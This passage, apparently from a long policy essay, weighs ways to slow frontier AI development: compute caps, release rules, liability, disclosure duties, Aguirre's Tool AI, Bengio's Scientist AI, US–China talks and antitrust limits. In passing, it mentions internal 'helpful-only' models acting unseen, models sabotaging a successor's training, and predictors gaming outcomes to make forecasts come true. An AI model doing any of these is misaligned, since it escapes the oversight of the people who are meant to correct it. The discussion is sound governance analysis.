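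The switch would also have some advantages. If each copy of a model needs 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Ord suggests that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers time to study them. But developers can spread the computing for running models over many sites more easily than a training run, so inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss more of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that limits on training are useful as a first screen but not enough by themselves.

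OpenAI made a similar switch in 2025 without any cap. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes it to better post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a language model to reason and follow instructions. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of the new post-training on top of $20 million of earlier training matches a model that cost $202 million under the old methods. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was still on course to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI saw the smaller training run as a response to competition and expected later models to need more computing again. A cap would rule out a return to larger training runs and leave developers with improving post-training.

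Some of the money would go into experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers using a lot of computing power to find efficient methods before committing to a long training run. A cap that didn't cover research would give them more reason to do this.

Chip controls give some idea of how developers respond to scarcity. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that tighter limits may have increased the value of models that people can run and adapt locally. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further, saying that the limits forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. It also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls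 had hindered innovation. But the study covered chip companies rather than AI developers, and OpenAI, which had far more chips, was becoming more efficient at the same time. Scarcity probably encouraged efficiency in China, but it can't have been the only cause.

Distillation is another way to develop models under a cap on training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the example of MiniMA, which was distilled from a version of Llama 2 with a fiftieth of the computing. If a rule counts only the final run, companies that trained large models before the cap can keep making small ones from them. That would protect incumbents, though perhaps not for long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, open models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year. A company whose models stopped improving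 would have to compete in other ways, such as by connecting them more closely to its customers' software, which would also let the models do more on their own.

### Rules that begin at release

A company can avoid a rule that applies only to products on the market by using its best model only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give reasons this could be more dangerous than releasing the model. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also let these systems read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. If something goes wrong, there are no customers or outside researchers to notice.

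The gap is widest in the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which regulators could enforce only after an external release. Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use is less clear. It applies to systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reads the second phrase as covering internal use, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the question open. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. A company might claim that exemption for a system that automates AI research, which is probably the internal use that regulators should worry about most.

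AI companies already use strong models internally because it is profitable. Nobody has shown that a release rule made any of them do so more, so the claim that such rules shift AI towards internal use is a prediction. Medical testing offers a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews test kits that companies sell to hospitals, but for decades it mostly did not review tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. A company could avoid review by having doctors send samples to its own laboratory. Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, offered nearly all of its tests this way. The agency issued a rule to close this gap in 2024, but a court struck it down in 2025.

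### Liability that rises with autonomy

If developers pay more for harm when a system acts without supervision, they have a reason to keep a person in charge. Mercedes-Benz's recent choices fit this prediction. Its Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in 2021, let drivers take their eyes off the road and watch videos, and Mercedes took full responsibility for accidents while the system was on. According to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class it launched in January 2026. The replacement does much more, but the driver has to watch the road and is responsible for accidents.

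Mercedes gave limited usefulness, not liability, as the reason. Its technology chief said the old system worked only in slow motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather. German buyers paid €5,000 to €9,000 for something they seldom used. Mercedes is also testing driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi, where it would have no driver to blame. The case doesn't prove that liability mattered, but it may have, because a manufacturer that pays for every accident has good reason to restrict a system to easy conditions.

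The replacement also shows a likely side effect. Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility for the old system, which did little, but leaves it with the driver for the new one, even though it does nearly everything. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that drivers will be able to take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but must always be ready to take over, and that a version due in 2027 will handle junctions and traffic lights in cities. An AI company could likewise leave responsibility with a person by having an employee approve each of an agent's actions. An employee who approved 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. To count as human direction, supervision would have to give people enough time and information to refuse.

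### Duties to disclose

A duty to report on AI projects burdens developers least when they have little to hide. The AI company Writer already scores highly on Stanford's transparency index, whereas a company with a secret AGI project would have to disclose it or break the law. Other developers might arrange to fall outside the duty. Kwon and Casper point out that the California and New York laws both cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and that New York's law applies only within New York. Neither law provides for independent verification of the reports.

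There is no good evidence yet that AI developers have moved or restructured to avoid these laws. But the economists Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang found that when American financial reporting rules became stricter after 2002, more small companies deregistered their shares so that they could stop reporting. Some did so to save money, but in others the controlling insiders seemed to want less scrutiny. An AI law that required developers to publish whatever dangers they found might also lead them to look less hard, so it would be better for the law to specify the tests.

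| Lever | What it discourages | What it favours | Likely unwanted effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Very large training runs | Smaller models, better algorithms, more computing per answer | Dangerous systems that stay under the cap | OpenAI made this switch for commercial reasons |
| Limits on chip sales | Large projects in the restricted country | Efficient models that need few chips | Efficient methods that weaken every limit on computing | DeepSeek's models, though the cause is uncertain |
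| Rule triggered by release | Selling or publishing risky models | Use inside the company | Strong models with few safeguards and no outside scrutiny | Medical tests; only predicted for AI |
| Liability that rises with autonomy | Systems that act unsupervised | Tools under human direction | Supervisors who approve everything | Mercedes fits, but gave other reasons; only predicted for AI |
| Duty to disclose | Secret projects | Developers with little to hide | Developers who leave the law's reach or avoid testing | Small listed companies; only predicted for AI |
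| Tax on customers' use | Selling AI services | Training and internal research | A faster race | Only predicted |

### Aguirre's combination of caps and liability

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, combines several of these levers so that one can cover the gaps in another. Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the most dangerous systems are those that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence together. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, a self-driving car only in autonomy, and GPT-4 only in generality. Aguirre calls AI that doesn't combine all three "Tool AI".

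Under his proposal, a developer could train a system that was strong in one property without permission. A system strong in two would have to be registered before training, and would need independent audits and an approved safety case before deployment. For a system strong in all three, the government would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training began. The developer would also face strict liability, and its executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee its safety.

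Aguirre would also ban any model that took more than 10^27 FLOP to train or used more than 10^20 FLOP a second in operation. The second limit is about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. For a distilled model, he would also count the compute used to train the larger model. MiniMA would then count for 102% of its parent's training compute rather than 2%, which closes that loophole.

The limits would do much less to restrict models that write long answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand tokens, and 10,000 times that amount is only a fiftieth of what Aguirre's operating limit allows in one second. The limit would stop very large systems that run continuously, but a developer could still make a smaller model far more capable in the way Ord describes. Liability and licensing would have to deal with these smaller models. Aguirre accepts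 that computation is a blunt measure, and that a limit would have to be quite low to prevent a dangerous AGI.

Aguirre expects companies to work on better and more specialized tools. A developer might use half of its allowance to train a general model and the other half to make it superhuman in one field. Small models can be very good at narrow tasks. Training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. Aguirre argues that good regulation changes the direction of innovation rather than the amount. This is probably too optimistic, since he concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer to arrive.

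### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants developers to build systems that understand the world without trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design "Scientist AI" and suggests three uses for it: helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and researching how to build smarter AI safely. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists.

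Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, and may pick up human goals and deceptions from it. The Predictor's training data instead separates established facts from records of what people have said. If someone writes that a drug works, the data records only that this person made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

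Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why with the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to be right. A system that gained from the effects of its predictions might similarly learn to make them come true.

Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of harm. Suppose a user asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor might estimate a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to serious harm. The software would then withhold the answer.

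Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They group possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. The chance of getting a dangerous one is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. As a hypothetical example, if the share were one in a million and training could raise it at most a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that the actual share and increase would be small because a Predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause a great disaster, and nothing in its training rewards such coordination.

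The proof addresses deception that looks deliberate, but not honest mistakes or misuse. Bengio and colleagues also have no finished method for sorting the training data. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI. Governments could fund this work now, but they can't yet point developers to a Scientist AI as a ready substitute for an agent.

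### Whether the boundary can hold

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents tend to outcompete tools. A person who must read and act on a tool's advice is slower than a rival who lets the system act, and an agent can also learn more by choosing its own experiments. Narrow systems face a similar problem. Aguirre notes that even driving, which looks like a narrow task, requires extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably enough. If general agents are much more useful, companies will pay a lot to keep them. For example, an agent might earn a company $50 million a year more than a supervised tool would, with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Strict liability would add an expected cost of $10 million a year, so the company would still choose the agent.

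People can also turn tools into agents. In a LessWrong discussion of Bengio's proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic describes a program that only rates chess moves. Anyone who always plays the top-rated move has a chess-playing agent, although the program hasn't changed. Similarly, a few lines of code could query a Predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not rule out such uses, and they leave the safety of the resulting agents for other work. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

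Defenders reply in the same discussion that agency is a matter of degree and that training makes a difference. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent, but one trained only to give accurate answers is much less likely to have goals of its own. The owner of such a system can choose not to build an agent around it. If the owner does build one, its goal is at least written in software that inspectors can read. This is an advantage, but another participant warns that a less agentic system may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing might bring back some of the agency.

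A law can regulate the assembled system without making agents impossible to build. Aguirre's proposed joint liability, for example, would let victims sue both the company that assembled an agent and the one that supplied the model. This should work reasonably well for products on sale, but it will work much less well inside AI companies, where research agents are most valuable and outsiders see the least. The rules on autonomy therefore have to cover internal use as well.

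The line between narrow and general AI looks harder to defend than the line between supervised and autonomous AI, because general models are already widely used and much of their value comes from their breadth. Regulators could allow general systems that only answer questions and focus on what general systems may do without a person's approval. Published weights would remain a problem, because liability is little use against an anonymous user who builds an agent at home. Aguirre accounts for this by defining a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so. Even a Scientist AI could therefore belong in his strictest licensed category if its developer released the weights.

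## Whether governments and companies would agree

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Six American AI and chip companies had promised to let outsiders audit their safety work. None of these agreements limits how fast anyone develops AI.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi Jinping visited the White House a few days later, and the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

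*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official announcements from both governments. They match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, and the Chinese government wrote "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. This difference in names is harmless, but a treaty would need both governments to define a dangerous system in the same way.

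The White House did not explain what counts as an incident for the US-China incident channel, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent for six hours and then shut it down, the lack of a definition would let China keep quiet about it without breaking a promise.

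Before the next round of talks, due in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the clearest result concerned weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent first said humans should have a part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which is much narrower. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024, but a government could keep either promise and still race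 to AGI.

Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Neither government seems to have published a list of these guardrails or said what came of the planned exchange on testing. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

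In public, Trump and Xi want different things from the talks. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi's statement is more compatible with a treaty but does not commit China to anything specific.

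Three days before the summit, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cites Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But it is evidence that some people near power in China take the danger seriously.

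Other governments have mostly made appeals. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, along with ten companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

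| Step in 2026 | What it commits anyone to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September | Further talks | No decisions the talks must reach |
| US–China incident channel, September | Warning each other of serious incidents | No public definition of an incident |
| White House accord with six companies, September | Internal controls and outside audits | No penalties and no limit on speed |
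| Paris Call, November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | No deadlines or common risk limits |
| Shenzhen statements, November | Human involvement in major military actions | No public method of checking |
| Guterres's appeal, November | Nothing yet | Depends on governments that reject global controls |

### What each side would give up

The United States is ahead of China in AI, and Trump told reporters in September that the lead was about a year, according to 华侨网's *离谱！特朗普：人类灭绝？我就担心中国* (2026). American negotiators would therefore presumably want both countries to stop where they are, which would leave China in second place, while Chinese negotiators would want to let both countries develop AI up to the same fixed level so that China could catch up.

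Washington could offer looser chip controls in exchange, which Roytburg reports were one of Xi's main requests in September. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they can buy under licence, because they are trying to build their own chip industry. He thinks that industry is many years behind. If he is right on both points, American chips are still worth offering, but they will become less valuable as Chinese chipmakers improve.

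American opponents of a slowdown argue that America's lead in AI is the best protection. If the United States slowed down under an agreement and China cheated, China could build AGI first. Trump has said he worries about losing the race, but not at all about extinction. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives promoted this view. The day after Trump's inauguration, for example, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". Wang's company stood to profit from a race, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

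The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not in a country's own interest. They say it makes a catastrophe more likely, partly by leaving less time for safety research and partly by raising the risk of nuclear war. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others, so winning may be worth less than people assume. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits people expect from racing at much lower risk.

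If AGI would not let one country dominate the others, a country would lose less by coming second and gain less by cheating on an agreement. Both points strengthen the case for an agreement. If AGI would give the leader a decisive advantage, sanctions probably could not deter cheating, and the agreement would have to rely on finding a secret project in time to stop it. Supporters and opponents of an agreement therefore disagree partly about how powerful AGI will be and how well inspectors can find hidden chips. Someone who expects a decisive advantage and is pessimistic about inspections has a coherent reason to want a lead, though the leader's own AGI could still go wrong.

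A lead also reduces that danger only if the leader uses it to slow down. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule that added at most 12 months would lower the risk from 75% to 47%. If all American companies used a year's lead to take those 12 months, they would finish level with China instead of ahead. AI Futures Project argues that the lead would last longer than this suggests, because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal. Suppose the two countries advance at the same speed, a year apart, and American developers then halve their speed. If China's speed doesn't change, it catches up in two years. If half of its progress comes from copying, its speed falls by a quarter and it needs four years.

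Ordinary safety rules would reduce America's lead over China much less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such rules affect the race so little that it is uncertain whether they help or hurt America. This is a good answer to people who oppose audits or safety tests because of China, but it does not apply to a pause of a year or more.

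### What the companies have promised

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company would adopt internal controls and hire an independent auditor to check whether those controls work. A committee of its board would evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he expected to name about ten people to oversee it. He also predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

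These audits might catch careless work, and the accord does not rule out turning its steps into law. Still, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework. If an auditor reported that a model was dangerous, the board that received the report could carry on without penalty under the accord.

Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because audits don't reduce what a lab stands to gain by hurrying. An audit slows a company only if someone can make it wait after a bad result. Even a fivefold increase in safety work, which the accord doesn't require, would reduce risk only about 30% as much as it would alongside a common rule on speed.

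Some leaders of AI companies support a slowdown. Hassabis and Amodei said in January that they would favour one if every competitor joined. By September Amodei was openly calling for one, and *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed the call. Altman also told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

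A company can easily promise to slow down if everyone else does, because it won't have to keep the promise as long as one rival refuses. The companies could make the promise more credible by signing a pledge that takes effect only once every named rival has signed, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only after enough large consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals had joined. No company would fall behind by signing early, and everyone could see which ones hadn't signed. But a pledge among competitors might violate antitrust law.

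### Why a private slowdown raises an antitrust question

The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies agreed not to train stronger models for a year, their customers could complain that they were paying for worse AI than competition would have produced. Private plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

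Companies can break antitrust laws by agreeing to hold back a technology, even if they don't fix prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

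The carmakers were holding back something that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back something they consider dangerous. That difference might not protect the AI companies in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger and said the society should take it to Congress.

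White House support alone would not exempt the companies from antitrust law either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Agreements on safety standards are usually easier to defend than limits on output, so the companies could probably share test methods or audit standards without much legal risk. An agreement to limit the size or timing of training runs would be much riskier.

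Congress could remove the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, since a company that obeys a law isn't making an agreement with its rivals. Companies can also lobby together for such a law. Congress could instead exempt an approved agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave companies an antitrust defence for carrying out certain government-approved plans, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

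A broad antitrust exemption would be risky because companies that meet to discuss how fast to train models could also agree to raise prices, or write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. According to Chen, 26 state attorneys general have urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. A limit set by a public agency would avoid most of this risk because the companies would not need to negotiate it with each other.

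### Proposals to pace American developers

The Pacing the Frontier letter, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" but not for an immediate slowdown. People who disagreed about when to slow down could all sign it, but it left the design of any limit to others.

A week later AI Futures Project published four tentative options for the United States to begin with at home.

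The simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They would keep earning money but could not train new models. They could still find ways to run their existing models more cheaply, and they might produce training data before the pause to use after it.

The second option would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from other research, so they would check that the company published the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share for capability research would therefore pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. AI Futures Project assumes that this share would still produce some capability progress, equivalent to using another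 5% of the company's computing for it. In Gan's formula, a total capability share of 10% would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 28.

Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. The rule would also have little effect if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so sceptics would have less reason to oppose it. But auditors would need to see enough of what models do to recognize AI research.

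AI Futures Project considers the fourth option the best if governments can manage it. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government would cap it, for example at a 1% existential risk per month. Three companies at that level for 18 months would create a total risk of about 42%. The hourly risk from one company at that level would be roughly 14,000 times what American aviation rules allow for a catastrophic failure in flight. AI Futures Project admits that the limit is enormously high, and that even this might be difficult to achieve.

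A limit on risk is the most flexible of the four options because a company could meet it by using safer methods instead of stopping. It is also the easiest to abuse because it depends on assessors' judgment. Companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could press for high estimates for a company it disliked. A fixed division of computing is cruder but treats every company alike, so it would be the safer choice until assessors have shown that their estimates are reliable.

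### The bills before Congress

Congress had not passed any of these limits by December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe three main bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but a company racing to automate its own research might not need to release anything.

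The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing. Its discussion draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and it also includes government evaluators and liability rules. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The whole takeoff in AI Futures Project's example lasts 18 months, so if the law passed when such a takeoff began, most of its measures would start too late to affect it. The draft has one Republican backer, and most bills need support from both parties to pass the Senate.

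Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As 华侨网 reports, it would halt advanced AI development until the federal government had written safety rules. It would act sooner than the SAFE AI Act, but its supporters would also have to overcome the administration's objection that slowing down helps China.

### Which small steps lead to larger ones

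Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. AI Futures Project would begin with American regulation and extend it to other countries as soon as possible. The United States could tighten its own limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up, so neither country would have to trust the other's promise for long.

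Some nuclear arms control treaties made later agreements easier, while others may have delayed further progress. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile sites, and the experience helped them carry out the larger START treaty a few years later. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, underwater and in space. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but the superpowers moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more than half of its tests after the ban. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force.

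An early AI agreement is most useful if it creates something that a limit on the speed of AI development would also need, such as chip records, trained auditors or shared tests of what models can do. The planned US–China exchange on testing could matter more than the statement about military AI if both sides come to measure dangerous abilities in the same way. American audits would also help if auditors learned to check how companies divide their computing. Auditors who check only whether each company follows its own safety policy will gain little of the experience needed to enforce a common rule.

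The incident channel could build trust, depending on what the two governments report. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that China would honour a pause. Suppose they also think a government willing to honour one would report a serious incident 80% of the time, and an unwilling one 40%. One report would raise their estimate to 18%, and a second would raise it to 31%. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a two-year delay, the chance of endless racing starts to fall once trust passes 17%. But a report about something trivial, or something American intelligence already knew, would hardly change the estimate.

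Small agreements can delay larger ones if politicians treat them as a substitute. The White House accord could have this effect, because a company can point to its auditors when Congress proposes a limit. Negotiators could reduce this danger by putting dates and triggers into the first agreement, such as a requirement for talks on a joint pause within 30 days of any test showing that a model can automate AI research. If AGI is only a few years away, negotiators may not have time to repeat the sequence that took decades for nuclear weapons, and would have to develop verification while negotiating the limit.
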